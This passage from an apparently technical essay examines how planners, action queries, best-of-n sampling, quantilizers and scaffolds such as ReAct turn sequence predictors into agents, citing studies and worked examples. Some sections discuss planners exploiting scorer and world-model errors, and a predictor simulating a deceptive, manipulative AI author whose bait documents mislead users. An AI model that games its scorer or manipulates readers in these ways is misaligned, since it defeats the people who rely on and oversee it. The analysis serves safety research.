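A planner makes this worse because it tends to choose plans that the model overrates, and the more plans it considers, the more likely this is. Suppose one plan is sure to earn 10 points and the model forecasts that correctly. Its rivals would all earn 0, but the model's forecasts for them are off by a random amount, typically around 10 points in either direction. With one rival, the planner makes the wrong choice 16 percent of the time. With ten rivals, it does so 82 percent of the time, and with a hundred practically always, because the highest forecast among them will be about 25 points.

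He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. For each agent, they compared the reward its model predicted for a series of actions with the reward the series actually earned. The predictions were nearly perfect for one or two steps and got worse with every further step, even for the agent's own usual behaviour. The errors were larger still for series the agent was unlikely to choose.

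They then let the search explore every action equally instead of following the network's probabilities. In the pole task, this free search did far better with the true rules than with the learned model. In the other two tasks, it failed completely with the learned model. When the search followed the network's probabilities again, it improved modestly on the network in two of the three tasks. So the probabilities save time and also keep the search among familiar actions, for which the model is accurate.

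Hamrick and colleagues saw similar effects. When they raised the search to 625 simulations per move, many more than in training, the median score fell by 4.7 points. A search that tried every action in turn did very badly, even with a perfect simulator, because the network's values were wrong for positions that the agent rarely reached. In a small Pac-Man game with mazes that the agent had never seen, search with the learned model helped a little up to about 125 simulations and hurt beyond that. A perfect simulator helped more, but much less than training on the new mazes did.

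Whether a world model is good enough therefore depends on the planner that uses it. The model must rank the plans this planner will consider in roughly the right order, over as many steps as the planner looks ahead, but it can be wrong about everything else. MuZero's model doesn't have to predict what the screen will look like, and it is good enough for a search that stays close to what the agent usually does. He and colleagues note that the theory behind such models guarantees the best possible plan only if the model gives correct values for every fixed rule of behaviour.

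This gives the builder of a predictor some protection. Anyone who adds a planner to find better plans than those in the data is searching where the predictor is least reliable. They can keep the search close to familiar actions, which limits the gain, or test the plans in the real world and correct the model, which takes time and access. But the protection shrinks as the predictor improves, because a full world model that is reliable even for rare actions is much easier to plan with.

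### Language models as simulators

Language models were not built for any one task, so they come closer to the general predictors in the proposal. RAP (Hao et al., 2023) puts tree search around a single language model. The model suggests actions, describes the situation that would follow each one, and helps to score the results, while ordinary code keeps track of the tree. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, RAP let a 33-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4, a much stronger model that reasoned step by step without search. It concludes that search can stand in for a substantially larger model. The evidence comes from one puzzle with a few simple rules, so it doesn't show how well the result would hold on other tasks.

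Others have applied the idea to computers and websites. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) notes that Gu and colleagues, whose system is WebDreamer, and Chae and colleagues use language models as simulators for agents that browse the web. *R-WoM* (2025) describes the usual procedure for an agent that operates a computer. One model proposes several actions, such as clicks. A world model predicts the next few screens after each, a scoring function rates each predicted sequence, and the agent carries out the first action of the best one. This can help the agent avoid harmful actions, such as deleting a file, without trying them first.

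Such a planner takes little code. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes a wrapper for agents that call outside software tools. The wrapper accepts any world model as a parameter, tries out tool calls on it, and revises the plan until the simulated results look acceptable. Running it can take a lot of compute, though. *GATS* (2026) states that the compute needed to search with a language model is proportional to the number of simulations times their length. A search with 20 simulations of 10 steps needs about 200 model calls before each real action, whereas Ruoss and colleagues needed 30 passes through a network thousands of times smaller than today's largest. *GATS* avoids this by having the language model help write down the effects of actions once, so that the search can then run without calling it.

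Some researchers doubt that language models can simulate well enough to support planning. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) argues that games expose language models' inability to reason consistently about possible futures, citing their trouble with even tic-tac-toe. The paper's remedy was to train a model to track the board reliably and then add search. Its criticism applies to the general-purpose models of 2024. A deeper problem, which isn't limited to those models, is that in RAP the model that predicts the results also helps to score them. If it wrongly predicts that a block is free to move, it is likely to give a high score to a plan that moves it. AlphaGo Zero could not make that mistake, because the rules of Go are in separate code.

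Several systems from 2026 add an outside check of this kind. *Lookahead-R* (2026) argues that earlier tree-search agents simulated lines of reasoning rather than what the tools would do. It adds a specialized model that predicts whether a tool call will succeed, how long it will take and how useful it will be. *Mind-Studio* (2026) writes the world model as a program and compares its predictions, pixel by pixel, with the output of a real Atari emulator.

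*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) deals with a planner's tendency to exploit the model's mistakes. One language model forecasts the results of machine-learning experiments, and another learns to propose experiments that the first rates highly. The system then runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds their results to the records used for forecasting. These are the proposals the forecaster is most likely to have overrated, so even a few tests do much to correct its forecasts. Anyone adding a planner like this needs computers to run the experiments as well as access to the predictor.

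## Asking a sequence predictor what a successful agent would do

The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues still needed a loop over the legal moves. A user can often do without the loop if the predictor was trained on records of agents' actions, because those agents chose their actions for reasons and the predictor has learned the pattern of their choices. Suppose a predictor is trained on a log of car trips that records every turn and each trip's total time. A driver who wants to reach the airport in 20 minutes can ask which way people turned at the next junction on trips there that took 20 minutes, and then turn that way. This is an action query, even though the driver doesn't ask what would happen after turning left or right.

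Bayes' rule gives the answer that an ideal predictor would return. For a situation $s$ and an action $a$,

$$P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = P(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

The first factor is how often agents in the data took the action. The fraction raises that frequency for actions that led to success more often than average and lowers it for the rest.

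### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used this idea to learn games and robot control from recordings, without letting the system try anything for itself. The usual methods for such recordings estimate the future reward of each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. Instead, they trained a transformer on sequences of the form

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots$$

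where $s$ is what the agent saw, $a$ is what it did, and $\hat R$ is the total reward it collected from that step to the end of the episode. The training corrected the model only for errors in predicting the actions. To use the finished model, a person enters the starting situation and a desired total. The model predicts an action, a short program carries it out and subtracts the reward from the total, and the model predicts again. If the person asks for 10 points and the first action earns 3, the next query asks for 7.

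In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on recordings of random walks through a small network of points, with a penalty for every step before the goal. When they requested the highest possible score from each point, the model produced shortest paths.

The main tests compared the model with CQL, a leading conventional method, and with a transformer that copied the recorded behaviour without any score in its input. Random play scores 0, and a score of 100 matches a professional gamer in the Atari games or an expert program in the robot tasks.

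| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Simulated robots (average of nine data sets) | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Key-to-Door (success rate) | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

In Key-to-Door, an agent is rewarded only for opening a door in the third room, which requires a key from the first. The model learned the task from 10,000 episodes of random actions, which succeed about 3 percent of the time. The Atari results are less reliable because they come from three training runs that differed widely in Breakout.

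Part of this skill comes from filtering. With plentiful robot data, a model that copied only the best tenth of the episodes did about as well as the Decision Transformer. With the scarce Atari data it did much worse, scoring 28.5 in Breakout, so the full model must have learned something useful from the poorer episodes. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method needs no special safeguards against overrated actions, which trouble planners that use a learned model, because it doesn't search for the highest forecast.

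The predictor's training was consequence-invariant, like the chess transformer's. The model has no goal until a user supplies one, which takes a single number. Given that number, it plays about as well as players trained with the usual methods, though only at the task in the recordings.

### When success was luck

An episode can go well because the agent acted well or because it got lucky, and the total reward doesn't distinguish the two. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the damage with a game of one move. A safe action always pays 1. A gamble pays 1 half the time, but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Another gamble never pays exactly 1. Suppose the recordings contain 100 tries of each action, and a user asks the model for 1 point. Of the 150 tries that earned 1 point, 100 were safe and 50 were lucky gambles, so the model gambles a third of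 the time and earns on average

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

The safe action would have earned 1 every time. A larger recording would contain the same proportions, so more data doesn't help. Paster and colleagues confirmed this with a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where new tiles appear in random positions. A Decision Transformer won about 57 percent of its games, and it did no better when trained on all 5 million recorded steps than on 5 percent of them.

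They fix this by grouping the episodes by what the agent did, in a way that doesn't depend on luck, and replacing each episode's score with its group's average. The gamble is now labeled −2.5, so a request for 1 point returns the safe action. With this change, the model won 81 percent of its games of 2048.

Sometimes no choice of target would help. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a good action nearly always succeeds but the recorded agents rarely tried it, while a bad action nearly always fails but they tried it constantly. If they tried the good action 100 times with a 99 percent success rate, and the bad action 9,900 times with a 1 percent success rate, each action would account for 99 successes. A request for success would then return the good action only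 half the time, and the user would succeed half the time instead of 99 percent of the time.

Bayes' rule suggests a simple correction. Dividing an action's probability given success by its ordinary probability gives a number proportional to its success rate, here 50 for the good action and about 0.5 for the bad one. A user who can read the model's probabilities can therefore rank the actions correctly with two queries and some division, and this procedure is a small planner. The ranking is unreliable for actions that are rare in the data. It also has the same error as in the hospital example whenever the recorded agents acted on information that the predictor doesn't have.

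Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the average result can fall short of the score requested. Suppose that each step departs from its expected result with probability at most $\epsilon$, that a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes reached the requested score, and that an episode has $H$ steps worth at most 1 point each. The shortfall is then at most

$$\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

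For 10 steps and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 1.2 points if one episode in ten reached the score. If only one in a hundred did, it is 10.2 points, which is more than any agent can earn in 10 steps, so the guarantee is worthless. Users can therefore trust the answer less when they ask for a rarer success.

Even when luck plays no part, this method generally can't combine the good parts of different episodes. Suppose that drivers from the north always cross a bridge and then turn into heavy traffic, while drivers from the south cross the same bridge and take a fast road. No recorded trip from the north was quick, so the predictor has no example to follow when asked for one, even though the log contains both halves of such a trip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which has a chapter on the Decision Transformer, calls this "the central limitation". When Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested simulated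 robots in mazes, using recordings of haphazard behaviour, the usual methods clearly did better. The Decision Transformer did better when the data was only 25 recordings of people guiding a robot hand to handle a pen.

A predictor used this way should therefore produce something close to the best behaviour on record, and only where success depended more on skill than on chance. A planner with an accurate world model, however, can find plans that nobody has tried.

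### Continuing a plan written in words

In memoirs, repair guides, laboratory notebooks and forum posts, people describe what they wanted, what they did and how it turned out. A *base model*, trained only to predict text, has learned to continue all of these. To make an action query, a user writes the opening of a document in which a competent person sets out a plan, and the model writes the rest. A title such as "How our team fixed the outage in ten minutes" takes the place of the desired score. The user needs to write only a few sentences, and anyone who can send text to the model can do it.

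*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) reports an early test of GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's models for text and code, without further training. The models wrote sensible plans for many everyday tasks, but a simulated agent often couldn't carry out the steps as written. Results improved when a smaller language model translated each step into an action that the simulation accepted. The scaffolds that developers have built since 2023 routinely handle this kind of translation.

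In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed an explanation for why such prompts work. On this account, a model trained to predict text simulates the agents it writes about rather than being one of them. It can simulate agents with any goals, but its own ability limits how capable they can be. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues find the idea basically right, but add that the model must simulate more than a single author, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. They treat the predictive account as plausible rather than proven, and list alternatives, including that the model is a loose collection of heuristics or a deceptive agent seeking power.

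In their own experiments, the model's output depended heavily on how the user began the document. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote a bland article explaining that no single solution exists. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it wrote an introduction promising a full solution. GPT-3.5 had been fine-tuned, and the ARC label did not seem to work on its base model, which also tended to repeat itself.

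These models are several years old, and their failures are weak evidence about current base models, which predict competent people much better. But better prediction doesn't remove the problem of luck. If a user asks for the diary of a man who turned $1,000 into $1 million in a month, even a perfect predictor will probably have him borrow heavily and bet everything on one stock. Most people who do that lose their money, and few of those who lose publish their diaries.

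### What seemed safe to ask, and the danger of predicting another AI

Hubinger and colleagues describe a language model as predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training data. A user can therefore condition on a report with a certain title having appeared, but not on the report being correct. For the same reason, they advise against attaching a planner directly to such a predictor. A planner that picks the action predicted to show the happiest people on camera may pick one that only makes people look happy.

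They propose asking instead what people would write while working on a hard problem in a world without powerful AI. They think this could be safe up to roughly what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in about five years. Below that level, they expect the approach to compete with agents, because a predicted human can plan as well as write. The system would therefore have no separate planner but would still use the planning ability of the people it predicts.

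The main danger is that the most probable author of the requested text may be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a request for an exceptionally strong game of chess, whose players would almost certainly have been people in 1990 but machines in 2022. Similarly, a request for brilliant research may lead a predictor to produce the text an AI would probably write, and that AI may be trying to manipulate its readers.

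Suppose the predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a powerful, hostile AI already exists and would produce the requested document as bait, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that people would write such a document this year. Once the user conditions on the document existing, the odds are 10 to 1 that the AI wrote it. This matters even if the predictor is not superhuman, because its best guess at a manipulative text could still do harm. The failure has the same form as the lucky gamble, since conditioning on an improbable success favours whatever explains it best, whether skill, luck, fraud or an AI.

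The risk grows as AI systems write more of the text that developers collect. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue an article about the future of AI, and it ended with the remark that "an AI writer" had written the article. They consider several ways to lower the risk:

- *Asking about worlds with less AI.* The user could condition on a disaster that destroys chip factories, or on a nuclear war that some researchers survive. This can't lower the probability below the predictor's estimate that a powerful AI exists already.
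- *Training only on human text.* A single leaked document could spoil the lesson that AI output never appears, and a hostile AI could still get people to write what it wants.
- *Asking for less.* The user could request only work that people might plausibly produce, and stop when more ambitious requests no longer improve the answers.

They also warn against feeding one answer back in as the start of the next query, because a year's research that appears overnight is even less likely to be human work than research that took a year. Scaffolds that run for many steps do this, usually with no attempt to keep the predicted author human.

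They also worry that consequence-invariant training may not rule out self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a predicted fall in a stock price that happens only because investors sell in response. When a model is trained on historical text, its predictions never change the outcomes, so training gives it no incentive either to account for its influence or to ignore it.

### Whether imitating people is safe

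The case for imitation is that a faithful copy of a decent person will do roughly what that person would have done. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) turn this idea into a formal design in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator underestimates the probability that its human demonstrator would take each action, and uses the leftover probability to ask her what to do. If the evidence suggests that she turns left 60 to 80 percent of the time and right otherwise, it might turn left 60 percent of the time, turn right 20 percent, and ask in the remaining 20. The questions quickly become rare as it learns. The aim is for events to go much as they would have with the demonstrator in charge, so that disasters she would avoid remain unlikely. Cohen and his coauthors call the imitator "relatively" safe. A base model lacks the crucial part of this design, a demonstrator to ask, because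 it learns from a fixed body of text by millions of people.

Keeping a system safe by having it imitate people limits what it can do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) accepts that an imitator should mostly act only as its mentor would, but gives this as a reason to want an agent that might outperform the mentor. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that any superhuman results usually come from doing the same things faster and more consistently. Still, a thousand copies of a competent engineer working day and night would accomplish far more than one engineer, even if no copy had a better idea than the original.

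The more basic objection is that a predictor imitating an agent also imitates its goals. People who carry out ambitious plans want things, and an accurate prediction of their next actions has to reflect what they want. If a user asks for the next move of a ruthless executive, the accurate answer is ruthless. Even a benign simulated person can behave unexpectedly in a strange setting. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company run on the answers of a simulated Bill Gates, who might work out from the questions that he is in a simulation, and they say it isn't clear how he would react. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's design for Scientist AI aims to address this by having the predictor treat what people write as evidence to explain rather than as behaviour to continue.

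The defence is therefore strongest when the person imitated is known and trustworthy, could do the task, and can be consulted. But people who want a predictor to act as an agent often want it to imitate an exceptional performer, achieve something few people have achieved, and act without waiting for a human. The more they ask for these things, the more the prediction depends on luck, on an unknown author's goals, or on the predictor's guess about another machine.

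## Best-of-n sampling: choosing among a predictor's outputs

An action query relies on the predictor's picture of success, which can include luck and fraud. Best-of-n sampling instead has the predictor make many ordinary attempts and leaves the choice to a scorer. It takes two lines of Python:

```
attempts = [model(task) for i in range(100)]
best = max(attempts, key=score)
```

Best-of-n sampling searches a short list of actions that the predictor supplies, rather than every possible action as Karnofsky's loop does, so most of the candidates are things a person might sensibly try. The scorer supplies the goal, and the predictor and scorer together make a planner.

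### How many samples it takes

If each sample succeeds with probability $p$, and the scorer always recognizes a success, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that gets a task right 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 samples, and a 99 percent chance in about 460. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, an even chance takes about $0.7/p$ samples, or about 700,000 for an answer that the model writes once in a million tries.

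Long tasks are harder because every step has to go right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a 20-step task 1.2 percent of the time ($0.8^{20}$), so it needs about 60 full attempts, or 1,200 steps, for an even chance of succeeding at least once. If a perfect checker picks the best of 5 samples at every step, a step fails only when all five samples fail, or 0.03 percent of the time ($0.2^5$). The model then completes the task 99 percent of the time with only 100 sampled steps. This requires a checker that can judge unfinished work, as AlphaGo Zero's network does for unfinished games.

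Selection also changes what kind of output the system produces. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become and averages this over the outputs the new system produces. For best-of-n sampling,

$$\text{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

An output can be selected only if it is among the $n$ draws, so selection makes it at most $n$ times more likely, which accounts for $\log n$. The other term arises because the selected output is typically slightly worse than the model's best possible output. The bound is 3.6 for 100 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

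This formula is only an upper limit on the divergence, though many researchers had treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, using a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the probability of the good output, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however large $n$ is. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same thing twice, as with long answers.

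### What sampling has added

WebGPT was an early use of best-of-n sampling. OpenAI built it in 2021 to answer questions using a web browser. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the performance of AlphaCode, DeepMind's program for programming contests, was still improving at a million samples per problem.

Brown and colleagues measured the effect on several kinds of task. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in published software, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt each. With 250 attempts, at least one succeeded for 56 percent of the bugs, while the best system then available fixed 43 percent with a single attempt. Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own grading tests to choose among the attempts, and a programmer with a new bug would seldom have such tests. About 11 percent of the problems had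 unreliable tests, but leaving those out changed the results little.

Each extra attempt cost less than a cent, so 250 attempts at a fault would cost about $1.80. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price. Any paying customer could have run these attempts without access to the model's parameters.

The formula overestimates success when applied to a whole set of problems using their average success rate. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of contest programming problems with one sample each and 7.1 percent with 10,000 samples each. If every problem had the same 0.02 percent chance, 10,000 samples would have solved 86 percent of them. The model's chance on most of the problems must have been close to zero, and sampling can find only solutions that the predictor is at least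 slightly likely to write. Eight base models from the Pythia family solved none of the problems, even with 10,000 samples.

Results in mathematics seemed better. Pythia-160M, a tiny base model, solved 0.27 percent of a set of competition problems with one sample and 57 percent with 10,000. But only the final answers were checked, so many of these successes were probably lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers, written by a much larger model for easier problems, and found the reasoning sound in over 90 percent.

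### Sampling from base models without a scorer

A base model's own probabilities can take the place of a scorer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The program writes 192 tokens (short pieces of text), then revises the text ten times before writing the next 192. For each revision, it picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and tends to keep whichever version is more probable under the model.

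Low-temperature sampling, a common method that takes less compute, sharpens the choice of each token separately, so its results can differ from those of sharpening whole answers. Suppose a model gives a 40 percent probability to an opening that leads to a single answer, and 60 percent to an opening that leads to two different answers, at 30 percent each. If both methods sharpen by the same power, sharpening each token picks the second opening 84 percent of the time, while sharpening whole answers picks the first opening 61 percent of the time, because its one answer is the most probable. Sharpening whole answers therefore takes later tokens into account when choosing earlier ones, as a planner does, but it selects for probable text.

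Karan and Du compared it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earned a reward. They ran the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained on a lot of mathematics. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a single final answer.

| Task | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Whole answers sharpened | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
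| Short programs | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

The method nearly matched reinforcement learning and needed no training, but generated about nine times as much text per answer. Most of the gain came from low temperature, which requires no extra computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cut the computing time by a factor of up to 12.6 by rewriting mainly where the model is unsure what comes next. Both methods need the model's probabilities, which a developer can withhold from customers, but not from users of an open-weight model.

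The results haven't carried over to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of Karan and Du's method on the AIME, a math contest for strong high-school students, using the base model Qwen3-4B. The method solved 10 percent of 90 older problems, the same as ordinary sampling. On 30 newer ones it solved 13.75 percent, against 9.58 percent for ordinary sampling and 13.33 percent for always taking the most probable next token. It also raised the share of answers that ended without a result from 12.2 to 22.4 percent.

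In the same test, ordinary sampling produced at least one correct answer in 16 tries for 30 percent of the problems. A perfect checker would have tripled the model's score by picking out those answers, while favoring more probable answers added almost nothing. These are small models, but the difference has a general cause. A model's most probable answer is its prediction of what a typical writer would say, and on a hard problem the typical writer is often wrong.

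### The scorer is the scarce part

Sampling a hundred answers takes little compute, but identifying the right one may be as hard as solving the problem. Software tests and proof checkers can check some programs and proofs automatically. A company choosing a merger has no such check, and it can't try out a hundred mergers. A person can judge the samples, but reading 700,000 of them at one minute each would take one person almost six working years.

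Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on competition mathematics. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 82.9 percent of problems, and with 10,000 for 98.4 percent. They then tried to pick out the correct answer without knowing it, by majority vote or with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Their best method chose correctly for 40.5 percent of problems with 100 samples and only 41.4 percent with 10,000.

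The rarer correct answers are, the more accurate a checker must be to pick them out. Suppose a model is right 1 percent of the time, and a checker passes every right answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 samples, the checker passes 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so an answer chosen at random from those that pass is right 17 percent of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't change this proportion. If only one answer in a million is right, the checker must pass no more than one wrong answer in a million for the chosen answer to have even a 50 percent chance of being right.

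The same checker also lowers the success rate on the 20-step task from 99 percent to about 78 percent, because it accepts one in twenty bad samples at each step.

### What happens when the scorer is wrong

As with a learned world model, choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for the scorer's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage this does. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers, used a small model to pick the best of $n$ answers, and scored the winner with the large one.

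As $n$ grew, the true score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ measures how well the small scorer agrees with the true one at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the agreement breaks down. For illustration, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, choosing among 10 samples improves the true score by 0.83 and choosing among 150 by 1.00. Choosing among 60,000 improves it by only 0.66, although the small scorer's ratings keep going up. Gao and colleagues devised the formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it held.

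Random errors in the small scorer would slow the improvement but couldn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to outputs unlike those in the scorer's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the scorer may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length stops helping. Larger scorers, and scorers trained on more comparisons, held up better. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the scorer, which theirs could not.

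More human judgments help only slowly, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found. With $M$ comparisons to train the scorer and a KL divergence of $K$, the greatest possible gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

In their model, $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ outputs, so the scorer can at most identify the best of those, and the best of a large random group is only a few standard deviations above average. Once $\log M$ is the smaller term, drawing more samples no longer helps. Doubling the gain would then require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The theory assumes that comparing two outputs gives no information about others, whereas real scorers generalize. Even so, their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 samples, followed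 the same curve closely.

Anyone adding a planner to a predictor this way must therefore obtain a good scorer. For software, tests that can serve as the scorer may already exist. For a goal like "make this company succeed", the scorer could cost far more than the samples, though much less than a leading model.

### Quantilizers: limiting the selection on purpose

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner that doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with always doing so, using the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's agent, a *quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the trades people normally make. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With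 a language model, a user can approximate this by drawing 100 answers and choosing at random among the 10 best.

A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the predictor. If one ordinary trade in a million would cause a crash, the chance with a quantilizer at $q = 0.1$ is at most one in 100,000 per trade, even if the score badly overrates such trades. The same bound limits average harm. If ordinary trades do \$1 of unmeasured harm on average, the quantilizer's trades do at most \$10 on average, so it is worth using if it raises measured profit by more than \$9 per trade.

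Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar limit, since it makes no output more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the predictor. But an even chance of finding a one-in-a-million success takes about 700,000 samples, which also bring an even chance of drawing a one-in-a-million disaster, and the scorer may give the disaster the higher score. The forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* compares two ways of restraining a planner. Penalizing KL divergence makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its score, with no limit set in advance for any single action. Penalizing the largest proportional increase in any action's probability produces a quantilizer.

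Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee on average harm holds only if unmeasured benefits are bounded. Otherwise, large hidden benefits from some trades can offset large hidden harm from others, so the average looks fine even though the quantilizer may pick mostly harmful trades. He also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. The quantilizers beat agents that maximized the score, all of which exploited flaws in it, but plain imitation of the recordings did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the games. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

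The limit is useful only if harmful answers are rare enough in the base distribution. If one in a thousand of a base model's answers comes from a simulated fraudster, and the scorer ranks those answers highly, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can return them up to 10 percent of the time.

The limit also weakens when the agent selects at every step. In the 20-step task, choosing the best of 5 samples at each step can make a particular course of action up to $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, times as likely. To keep this increase within a factor of 10 over the whole task, the agent could discard only the worst 11 percent of samples at each step. The same limit of 10 applies to good courses of action, so a task that succeeded 1.2 percent of the time without selection would succeed at most 12 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the unrestrained planner.

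## Scaffolds: from Auto-GPT in 2023 to the harnesses of 2026

A quantilizer, like best-of-n sampling, ends with an answer that somebody still has to carry out. A scaffold carries it out, returns the result to the model and asks for the next step. In outline, the program can be this short:

```
history = [instructions, goal]
while True:
    reply = model(history)
    command = find_command(reply)
    if command == "finish":
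        break
    history += [reply, run(command)]
```

Suppose the goal is to make a failing software test pass. The scaffold puts the goal in a prompt, along with instructions such as "write one command at a time". The model continues the text by proposing an action, perhaps a command that lists the files in a folder. Ordinary code extracts the command, runs it, and adds the output, called the observation, to the prompt. The model then gets the whole history and proposes another command, and the process repeats until it writes the command that ends the task.

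The model's parameters don't change during a task, so its only memory of the task is the text the scaffold sends. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and a long task will exceed it. The scaffold must then drop the oldest text, replace it with a summary, or let the model keep notes.

In this loop, the scaffold provides affordances and a memory, and the model chooses each action. The loop is therefore an action query repeated many times, and nothing in it compares possible actions.

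### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, built an early loop of this kind around PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Without further training, they gave the model one to six written examples of a person solving a similar task, including each thought, action and observation, and the model continued in the same form. A thought such as "now I need to find a desk lamp" has no effect outside the prompt, but it helps the model keep track of its plan.

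Two of their tests required many actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, where a task can take an expert more than 50 steps. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to find and buy one that fits a description.

| Method | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% | 40% |
| The same loop without written thoughts | 45% | 30% |
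| Earlier system that learned from demonstrations | 37% | 29% |
| Human experts | not tested | 60% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of several attempts, and ReAct averaged 57 percent over six prompts. The earlier ALFWorld system had learned from 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task, while ReAct's prompts contained two, which Yao and colleagues could write in an afternoon or so.

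The loop helped less with questions about Wikipedia, where the model could search for a page, look up a phrase or give its answer. With the loop, the model got 27.4 percent of the harder questions right, against 29.4 percent when it reasoned without looking anything up. Yao and colleagues read 50 of the loop's failures. In 23 percent, the search had returned nothing useful, and 47 percent were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. They suspected that the repetition came from always taking the most probable next word. That seems plausible to me, since a text that already contains the same failed search three times makes a fourth quite likely.

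*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the successes to the close resemblance between the examples and the task, rather than to the mixing of thoughts and actions. It reports that even using synonyms could upset the results. If this is right, whoever writes the examples supplies part of the plan, and so must already know roughly how to do the task.

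### Auto-GPT

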